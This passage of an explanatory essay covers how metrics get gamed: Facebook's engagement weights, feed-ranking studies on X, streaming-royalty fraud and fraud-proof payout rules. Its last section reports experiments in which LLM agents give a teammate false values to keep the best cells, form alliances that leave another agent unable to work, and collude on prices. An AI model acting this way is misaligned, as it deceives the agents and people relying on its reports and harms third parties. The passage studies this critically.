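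MSI gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. One employee warned that this could favour controversial posts and let in spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

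In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles about animals struggled to spread. A BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from readers who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

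Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

These accounts are good evidence that publishers and parties understood the incentive, but weaker evidence of how much it changed their behaviour. The Polish figure is one team's own estimate, and a party that insults its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. BuzzFeed also had a commercial reason to complain, because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

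A clearer case of gaming emerged in 2019, when Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic, according to Cunningham and colleagues, was to copy posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement, so the pages got real engagement without adding anything of their own.

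By Facebook's own measures, the 2018 change partly worked. People spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite a test in which the new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. They also cite a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in well-being, although improving it was the stated purpose of the change.

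Facebook later cut several of the weights. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for health and civic posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that this limited false content. Staff proposed extending the cut to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI, the proxy metric that the change was meant to correct.

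In 2021 Facebook went further with political posts and stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on data that people can manipulate. Facebook also cut the weight of the "Angry" reaction to zero, though the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people had used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often. In 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, decided to treat political posts more like other posts again, according to its *Our approach to political content* (2025).

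### What the ranking selects on its own

When a platform optimises for a proxy such as comments by giving them more weight, arguments move up the feed even if nobody changes what they post. Publishers game the proxy when they notice this and write posts to start arguments. The two effects are mixed together in Facebook's documents, but Milli and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of ranking by comparing two selections of tweets for the same people at the same moment.

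In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

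| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test which rankings bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

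The study in the last row is the most direct test of engagement as a proxy for value. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. For political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostility without this drawback.

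The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm affects the chronological timeline too. It leads users to some of the accounts they follow, and authors may already have learned to write what it rewards.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated which kind of engagement was responsible. They asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. The table shows the average correlation between users' values and those in various sets of posts, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact opposite.

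| Posts compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm moved up | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they replied almost as readily to posts that didn't. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The feed may therefore show more posts that users disagree with to those who reply to argue. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 were replies, and the weights may have changed by the time of the study in autumn 2024.

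*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, found 39% more toxic content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The increase was 80% for left-leaning users and not significant for right-leaning users. But engagement weights may not be the only cause of such differences. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that Twitter's algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts, largely because it gave much more exposure to Elon Musk, the platform's owner.

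### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

Finding out how a ranking affects people requires an experiment, because an audit shows only what the ranking selects. Most such experiments have measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, often using a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that re-ranked the X feeds of American users for a week before the 2024 election. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of the feed. A browser extension moved them far down the feeds of some users, which cut exposure by 91%, and added more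 of them to the feeds of others, which raised exposure by 23%. Compared with users whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

Oddly, a large cut and a modest increase had effects of similar size, but both estimates are imprecise. The true warming could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

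The changes had no statistically significant effect on engagement, but a platform that adopted them might still lose some engagement. Users in the group with fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in its control group. The study was too small to tell whether this drop was real, but a drop of that size would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

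In a larger and longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. On average, these alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

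Two of the five alternatives reduced polarisation significantly on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from reliable sources. People reported slightly worse experiences overall, especially with the added news. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The increase on X suggests its existing ranking wasn't maximising the time people spent there.

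The polarisation result passed only the usual 5% significance threshold. With ten planned outcomes, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is up to 40%. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes luck a less likely explanation, but the effect is small in both studies.

Switching to a chronological feed seems to do less. Experiments with Meta in 2020 found that it had no effect on polarisation on Facebook or Instagram. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. The experiment had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching feeds in either direction did not change affective polarisation. But *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people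 who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives a likely reason for the asymmetry. Users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching it off. An experiment that turns an algorithm off can therefore show no effect even if the algorithm had one earlier.

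### Creators who choose between quality and clickbait

A browser extension changes what one person sees, but creators still write for everyone else's ordinary feed, so these experiments can't show how creators would respond if a platform changed its ranking for all users. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models that response. Creators compete for a reader, and each decides how much quality and clickbait to put into a post. Both raise engagement, and clickbait takes less effort. But readers dislike clickbait and won't read a post if its clickbait outweighs its quality.

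In a simple model, engagement is quality plus clickbait, and the reader's benefit is quality minus clickbait. Suppose a creator spends 60 hours on a post, and each unit of quality takes an hour. The table shows how the creator's best choice changes with the time each unit of clickbait takes.

| Hours per unit of clickbait | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
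| 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| More than 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The first two rows show that quality falls when clickbait takes more time to make, because creators still need it to win and now spend 20 of their 60 hours on it. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their algorithms, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

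That advice needs care. In both rows, the clickbait cancels out the quality, so readers are no better off. Immorlica and colleagues don't study the case in the last row, because they assume that clickbait always takes less effort than quality to gain the same engagement. If a platform could make clickbait take more effort than quality, creators in this version would drop it altogether.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that engagement ranking can be worse for readers than choosing posts at random. Suppose a post that takes no effort, such as a holiday photo, is worth 10 to the reader. If the platform picks posts at random, creators make no effort and the reader gets 10. If it ranks by engagement and clickbait takes no effort to add, competing creators add it until the reader's benefit falls to zero. This result requires that all readers tolerate clickbait equally. When their tolerance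 differs, engagement ranking is sometimes better for them than random selection.

Ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when readers differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, because each creator then has to target a small group, which doesn't justify much effort. It can't happen when readers are identical, as the table shows.

The model also predicts that better posts contain more clickbait, because readers put up with more of it when the post is good. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with tweets from the audit by Milli and colleagues, using likes as a measure of quality and the author's anger as a measure of clickbait. The correlation was weak (0.13) in the engagement-ranked timelines. But likes are also a form of engagement, and an angry tweet may get more of them without being any better.

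### What engagement gets right

Engagement does carry information about what people value. Cunningham and colleagues, summarising a workshop with 18 experts, many of them from the platforms, report that several companies kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users visited less often and spent less time. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

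People may return out of habit, so more visits don't prove that they are better off. But in the same experiments, chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds also used quality scores, which may explain why they showed a smaller share of these posts.

The workshop's participants thought that bookmarking a post or watching a video for a long time was a better predictor than a quick click of whether people would keep using a platform. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising only clicks to also counting viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run.

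### Surveys, quality scores and approval across groups

Platforms can also survey users, for example by asking whether a post was worth their time. Because the platform picks respondents at random, a creator can't send supporters to answer. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to this question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

Few people answer surveys, however, so platforms must predict what everyone else would say. One company reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. People also answer differently depending on whether they are asked if they like a post or if it is good for the world.

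A longer conversation may reveal more about what users want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. People who filled in a structured form instead of being interviewed showed no clear preference.

Quality scores rate a post independently of who is reading it. Using them can reduce engagement in a short test but increase it later. When Facebook stopped using many of these scores for a random group of users, the group's activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. YouTube found that demoting "trashy" videos cut viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months viewing time had recovered and begun to grow. Since platforms often test changes for only a week or two, they could easily reject a ranking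 that would have kept more users. But a quality score is still a proxy, and creators can learn to satisfy it.

Bridging-based ranking instead rewards posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans like one post, while 30% of each like another. If the parties are the same size, the first post gets more likes overall, 32% against 30%. If the platform ranks posts by approval in the less favourable group, the second ranks higher, with 30% against 4%. Under this system, a party gains nothing in the ranking by attacking its opponents to please its own supporters.

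X uses a similar idea to choose which user-written corrections, called Community Notes, to display under posts. Twitter's researchers found that notes with support from both sides were more helpful and better at correcting false claims. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook also found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better.

The evidence for whole feeds is less encouraging. One of the five alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. On its own, this had no significant effect on polarisation, and people spent less time on X. Using real approval from both sides might work better than a model's predictions, but it would also give people a reason to fake that approval. A campaign could create accounts that pose as opponents, have them like the other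 side's posts to build up a record, and then use them to approve its own posts.

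## Music streaming: fake plays and a shared royalty pool

Music streaming services count engagement, as social media platforms do, but use it to divide money. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and listen as much as they like. The service keeps part of the fee and passes the rest to artists, songwriters and record companies. Most large services do this pro rata, meaning they put the money in a single pool and divide it in proportion to plays. Manufacturers use the same rule in a shortage when they divide supply in proportion to orders. Since the pool is fixed, every fake play takes money from other artists.

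### One account with 10,100 plays

Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $10 a month and the service keeps $3 of each fee, which leaves a pool of $700. Ninety-nine of them play 100 tracks each. On the last account, a program plays 10,100 tracks, all owned by the person who set it up. That is 50.5% of the month's 20,000 plays, so the owner collects $353.50 for a $10 subscription. The other artists earn 3.5 cents a play instead of the 7 cents they would have earned without the program.

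The program can be profitable with far fewer plays than that. It earns back its subscription fee at 144 plays, less than one and a half times what an ordinary subscriber plays.

The main alternative is per-user, or user-centric, division. Each subscriber's $7 goes only to the tracks that subscriber played, so the program's owner would get back $7 of the $10, however many tracks the program played.

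Artists can game the pool without fake accounts. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks, *Sleepify*, and asked fans to stream it while they slept. The subscribers were real and nobody lied, but the plays didn't measure how much anyone enjoyed the music.

### The prosecution of Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran fake accounts from 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he bought email addresses in bulk, registered accounts under invented names and ran them on rented cloud computers. He often paid for family plans, which cost less per user.

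In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the operation. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. To play that many, an account had to start a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. He estimated that each play earned half a cent. At that rate the accounts would have earned about $1.2 million a year, or about $95 a month each. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

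Smith soon had more trouble finding songs than accounts. A billion plays of one song would have looked suspicious, so he had to spread the plays across many songs. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", he told two associates in 2018. That year he began working with the head of an AI music company, which later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for at least 15% of the revenue they generated. Smith eventually had hundreds of thousands of songs, which he gave random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited to invented artists, such as "Calm Knuckles". He had started faking plays before he used AI, but cheap AI songs let him fake more without concentrating them on any single track.

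By June 2019 the AI songs had 88 million plays and were earning about $110,000 a month. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

Companies had noticed Smith long before that. In 2018 a distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to withdraw his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud the following year. He denied everything, and the scheme continued for another five years.

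Software actually played the songs, much as the busy-loops on computing clusters actually occupied the processors. But Smith also lied about who owned the accounts and what they were doing, so the case combines gaming a proxy with misreporting.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). In *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, Cooke (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years and describes the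 conviction as the first for streaming fraud in the United States.

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The money came from other people's royalties, but each person lost very little. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) puts the streaming industry's 2023 revenue at $27.6 billion. Smith took a little over $1 million a year on average, so an artist who earned $10,000 a year from streaming would have lost roughly 40 cents a year.

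Fraud as a whole costs much more. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of $300 million a year, which is about 1% of that revenue, or around $100 for the same artist. Any such estimate is uncertain because nobody can count the fake plays that go undetected.

### When fake accounts pay

The economist Hao Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends the pro rata pool. In Yu's model, a fake account can make only a limited number of plays before the service detects and removes them. For an artist with almost no real listeners, fraud pays only if

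undetected plays per fake account / plays per average listener > cost of a fake account / amount it adds to the pool.

With a $10 subscription that adds $7 to the pool, the limit is 10/7, or about 1.43 times the average listener's plays. Artists with a real audience have slightly less to gain, because their fake plays also reduce what their real plays earn. The model therefore predicts that artists with the fewest real plays will cheat first, which fits Smith's invented artists.

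If accounts can exceed the limit undetected, fraud spreads until a fake account earns no more than it costs. The table applies Yu's formula to a large service that anyone can join as an artist, using the same $10 and $7.

| Undetected plays per fake account, relative to an average listener | Fake plays as a share of all plays | Honest artists' loss of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0% | 0% |
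| 1.5 times | 14% | 5% |
| 2 times | 57% | 29% |
| 3 times | 79% | 52% |

Yu finds it reassuring that fraud has an upper limit, but the limit is high. Some real fans surely play three times as much music as the average listener, so a service can't remove every account that does. However, the table counts only the subscription as a cost. Smith also had to pay for cloud computers, songs and people to register accounts, and he went to prison. Identity checks would raise the cost further.

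Yu also shows that fraud can increase the income of the worst-off artist, because small artists who cheat take income from big ones. But a small artist who stays honest loses the same percentage of income as a star.

### Play thresholds and charges

At the end of 2023 Spotify announced that a track would need at least 1,000 plays in the past year to earn royalties. This hurts new and niche artists. At half a cent a play, a track with 900 genuine plays would have earned $4.50, so an artist with 100 such tracks loses $450 a year to tracks above the threshold.

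A threshold of 1,000 plays per track per year should make it harder to hide fake plays by spreading them across many tracks. But at the rate in Smith's 2017 email, he could still have met it on about 240,000 tracks if all the plays had been on one service.

Yu argues that a threshold can increase fraud. If it is lower than the number of plays cheats already reach, they carry on as before. If it is slightly higher, they fake just enough extra plays to qualify, which reduces the value of everyone's plays and leaves all artists worse off, including the cheats. This argument applies only to thresholds low enough that no cheat gives up. A much higher threshold might drive some cheats out, but it would also exclude a larger number of honest artists.

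Spotify also introduced charges for artificial plays, which make fraud more expensive without taking money from artists just because they are small. But artists can't control who plays their music, so an honest artist could be charged because a hired promoter secretly bought plays or a rival sent bots to cause trouble.

Charges also depend on detection, which is difficult even in theory. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under pro rata division, it is NP-hard to find the group of artists, up to a given size, who could have profited most from fake accounts. This means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Services may still catch many cheats in practice. The proof covers only play counts, and services can also check payment cards, internet addresses and listening times.

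### Dividing the money so that fraud doesn't pay

Ghosh and colleagues look for rules that make fake accounts unprofitable, so that services have less need to detect them. They call a rule fraud-proof if adding fake subscribers never earns an artist more than those subscriptions cost. Pro rata division fails this test, but per-user division passes both it and a similar test for bribery, in which an artist pays real subscribers' fees in return for plays.

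Per-user division mainly hurts artists whose fans listen a lot. A subscriber who plays ten tracks a month gives each one 70 cents, while a subscriber who plays 1,000 gives each one 0.7 cents. An artist popular with heavy listeners can have many more plays than another artist and earn less.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can guarantee a limit on how much more one artist earns per play than another. For example, if every play had to earn at least a tenth as much as any other, a program could always collect more than its subscription cost by playing enough tracks.

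Their own rule, ScaledUserProp, is meant to reduce the gap. The service takes a larger cut from people who listen little and a smaller one from people who listen a lot. Each play pays the artist the same amount until a subscriber's whole fee is used up. After that, additional plays reduce the amount paid for each one. The table applies three rules to the earlier example.

| Rule | Program's tracks collect | Profit after the $10 subscription | Other artists earn per play |
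|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $353.50 | $343.50 | 3.5¢ |
| Per-user | $7.00 | −$3.00 | 7.0¢ |
| ScaledUserProp | $10.00 | $0 | 6.97¢ |

ScaledUserProp pays the same as the pro rata pool unless some subscribers play more than 1.43 times the average, the level at which Yu finds that fraud becomes profitable. Artists with very devoted fans earn less per play than they would from a pro rata pool without fraud, but generally more than under per-user division. Artists with occasional listeners earn less than they would under per-user division.

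Ghosh and colleagues tested the rules on 27 billion plays by about 583,000 people. They compared the 100 artists who earned the most per play with the 100 who earned the least. ScaledUserProp was the fairest of the fraud-proof rules by this measure, though it lowered the highest earnings more than it raised the lowest. The data show how each rule would redistribute money, but not how listeners or cheats would respond.

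The least fair rule splits each subscriber's money equally among all the artists that person played, even once. It also rewards false identities, as the uniform rule does in supply chains, and Smith already had thousands of invented names to use. If a subscriber's $7 is split between two artists, each gets $3.50, but if one of them poses as two artists, that artist gets $4.67.

Under ScaledUserProp, the program in the example breaks even, which leaves no margin for error. The guarantee assumes that every account pays the same fee. If a service had treated each member of a discounted family plan as a full-price subscriber, Smith's accounts could have made a profit again. Ghosh and colleagues also leave free, ad-supported accounts for future work.

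A service could instead combine pro rata and per-user division. By Yu's formula, if fake accounts can make twice the average number of plays undetected, the service can divide up to 43% of the money pro rata without making fraud profitable. Artists with devoted fans would then lose less than they would under full per-user division.

### When a better metric increases gaming

Services could also keep the pool and make the play count harder to game, for example by filtering out more fake plays. However, *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a metric harder to game can increase gaming. The effect depends on whether scores set payments, such as wages or credit terms, or rank people for a fixed number of places.

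When scores set payments, a better metric reduces how much each unit of gaming adds to the score, but people who rely on the score also trust it more and pay more for each point. If differences in gaming account for most of the variation in scores, the increase in trust outweighs the drop in gaming's effectiveness, so a partial improvement in the metric increases gaming.

Suppose an employer values each point of a worker's true quality at $10 but pays for each point of the score according to how much of the variation in scores reflects quality. Quality has a standard deviation of one point. The time workers spend gaming the score has a standard deviation of one hour and is unrelated to quality.

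| Points added by an hour of gaming | Pay per point | Pay for an hour of gaming | Rise relative to the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 | $3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 | 0.89 |
| 1 | $5 | $5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | $8 | $4 | 0.45 |

As the metric improves from the first row to the third, an hour of gaming earns more, even though it adds fewer points. Only further improvement makes gaming less rewarding. The last column covers the case where the employer instead promotes a fixed number of top scorers. Trust in the metric then doesn't affect the number of promotions, and as the metric improves, an hour of gaming moves a worker less far ahead of the others. Gans and Kominers prove that in their model, improving the metric always reduces average gaming when people compete for a fixed number of places.

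They also find that gaming can help match people to opportunities, depending on how prizes rise with performance, and that a perfect metric isn't always best for this matching. These results are theoretical, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

A royalty pool sets payments, but it doesn't fit the first case neatly, because its payment per play doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts the count. In Yu's model, better detection steadily lowers the limit on fraud. Better detection is more likely to increase the reward for fake plays when record companies or advertisers use play counts to decide how much to pay an artist. If a service removed half the fake plays, these companies might trust the count more and offer more money for each additional play, including the remaining fake ones. A festival that books the ten most-played artists would not create that problem, since it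 has ten places to fill however reliable the count is.

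## AI agents that compete for shared capacity

Michael Smith's programs played songs only because he had set them up to do so. An LLM agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions to meet a given objective, might discover without being told to that it can get more capacity by inflating a request or making a false report. Agents that submit computing jobs or reserve capacity for their users would have many chances to try this.

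Gaming is only one reason a group of agents might overload a server or leave it half idle. The agents may also misjudge what the others will do, or avoid capacity they wrongly believe is unavailable. A penalty for large requests would deter agents that profit from them, but it wouldn't help agents that all guess wrong.

### Five agents and one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a server that can supply 20 units of computing capacity per round. Five agents, which provide image, text, video, code and voice services, each request between 2 and 8 units. The more an agent receives, the higher its score. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server cuts everyone's allocation:

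amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requests)².

Under the proportional rule, inflated requests change how much each agent gets, but the whole supply is still allocated. If the fraction is squared, excess requests also waste capacity.

| One agent requests | The other four each request | The one receives | The others each receive | Total supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
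| 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An agent gets the most in that round by requesting 8, whatever the others do. If all five request 8, each gets half of what it would have received if all five had requested 4, and half the server's capacity is lost.

Huang and colleagues ran five rounds with each of three prompts. One ranked the quality of the agents' own work above avoiding the cuts, another reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The server had to cut allocations under every prompt, but it lost less capacity when the prompt did not rank the agents' own quality first. Some agents never lowered their requests, which Huang and colleagues interpret as waiting for the others to lower theirs.

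That interpretation may be right, but the experiment had no baseline. If agents picked numbers between 2 and 8 at random, their requests would exceed 20 in about 90% of rounds, so the cuts alone are not evidence of strategy. The agents' response to the order of their goals is better evidence. The agents also had no fixed need to misstate, since more capacity always helped them. An agent that puts its own quality first and requests 8 units is following its prompt.

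Huang and colleagues don't name the model in this experiment. The models they name elsewhere in the paper, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well out of date by late 2026. They conclude that prompts alone can't solve the problem and that such systems may need hard limits. One such limit is the uniform rule, which would give each of the five agents 4 units no matter how much more they requested. Dominant Resource Fairness applies a similar limit when a cluster has several resources to divide.

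### Alliances and false reports

Two other experiments by Huang and colleagues give clearer evidence of deliberate gaming. In one, three agents share a GPU. Each agent has to run a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and its objective is to finish both as cheaply as possible. The GPU costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent starts with $180, just enough to run the first stage at the lower price, and earns $500 when it completes that stage. An agent that has just finished a stage may move one of the others to the front of the queue.

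The initial order was A, B, C. In four of six runs, A finished its first stage and then moved C ahead of B, but it never helped B. C usually helped A in return, and when moving another agent was free, A and C tended to take all 20 cheap hours between them. B then couldn't afford even its first stage. In one run, A wrote that the plan "leaves no cheap hours for Agent B". An $80 charge for each move made such alliances shorter and left fewer agents shut out.

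This looks like the drivers' arrangement at Reagan National Airport, though here the motive is on record. The alliance between A and C shut out B, but it also allowed them to complete two jobs. If nobody had changed the order, the three first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours. No agent could then have paid the $600 for an expensive second stage, and none of the three jobs would have been finished.

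The other experiment involved misreporting. Two drones explored a grid in which each cell had a hidden value. The first drone knew the values and reported them to the second, which chose a cell before the first did. Each drone's objective was to maximise the team's score and, secondarily, its own.

In one round, the four available cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first drone reported that the cell worth 2 was worth 0, and that the cell worth 1 was worth 2. The second drone took the cell worth 1, which left the cell worth 2 for the first drone. The team scored 3 points, as it would have with honest reports, but the first drone got the larger share.

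Across eight runs, 72 of 128 reported values were false, and the most common errors swapped 1s and 2s. That pattern fits a drone trying to keep the best cells without hurting the team. However, the runs included no comparison group of drones whose only goal was the team's score, so it is unknown how many of the 72 were ordinary mistakes.

Agents can also cooperate to keep prices high. Huang and colleagues simulated three sellers who set prices for identical goods and, unlike the LLM drivers in the Manhattan simulation, could message each other. Each had to maximise its own profit over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed high. They saw collusion in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none when the prompt also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also gave the sellers a patient personality. With so few runs, the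 differences could easily be due to chance. In one run, the sellers charged 50% above cost from the first round and wrote about avoiding price wars.

### Requests when there is no room

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a game in which, unlike in the server experiment, an agent gains nothing from an excessive request. In each round, three or four agents decide separately whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve only one or two of them. An agent wins a point if it makes a request and there is room, or if it stays out and the system is overloaded; otherwise it loses a point. The prompt told each agent to win as many points as possible. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could see how many requests there had been in the last five to ten rounds.

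The 43 runs lasted between 30 and 100 rounds. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The baseline was a group of agents that request at random, with average demand equal to capacity. With four agents and two units, each agent would request a unit with probability 1/2. Three or four agents request in five of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so the system would be overloaded in 31.25% of rounds.

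The coin flip is a demanding standard for agents whose only goal is to win points. If the other three are flipping coins, the fourth has a 50% chance of winning by making a request and only a 12.5% chance by staying out, so it should always make a request. The temptation disappears when

chance that at most one of the other three makes a request = chance that all three do.

When every agent makes a request about 65% of the time, no agent can gain by changing its own rate, and the system is overloaded in about 57% of rounds.

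| Four agents, two units | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Random requests at the self-interested rate | 57% |
| Larger models | 73% |

The smaller models did about as badly as self-interested players who choose at random. Only the larger models did clearly worse than self-interested players would be expected to do.

Mori and Johnson explain the overloads by the similarity of the agents, which see the same history and reason about it in the same way. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

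variance of total demand = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

When the choices of four agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their total demand is 2.5 times what it would be if they chose independently. Demand therefore exceeds capacity more often.

Synchronised choices can't be the whole explanation. If average demand were two units, three or more agents could make requests in the same round at most two-thirds of the time, however closely their choices were synchronised. The larger models exceeded that limit, so they must also have made too many requests on average. In runs where three agents had the same personality, their choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated. They seem to have been more alike in how often they made requests than in when they made them.

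The overload rate depended heavily on the agents' prompts. With three agents and one unit of capacity, agents whose prompt described them as cautious caused an overload in 25% of rounds, close to the random baseline of 26%. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents that expected trends to continue and 89% for optimists, whose prompt told them to expect that there would be room.

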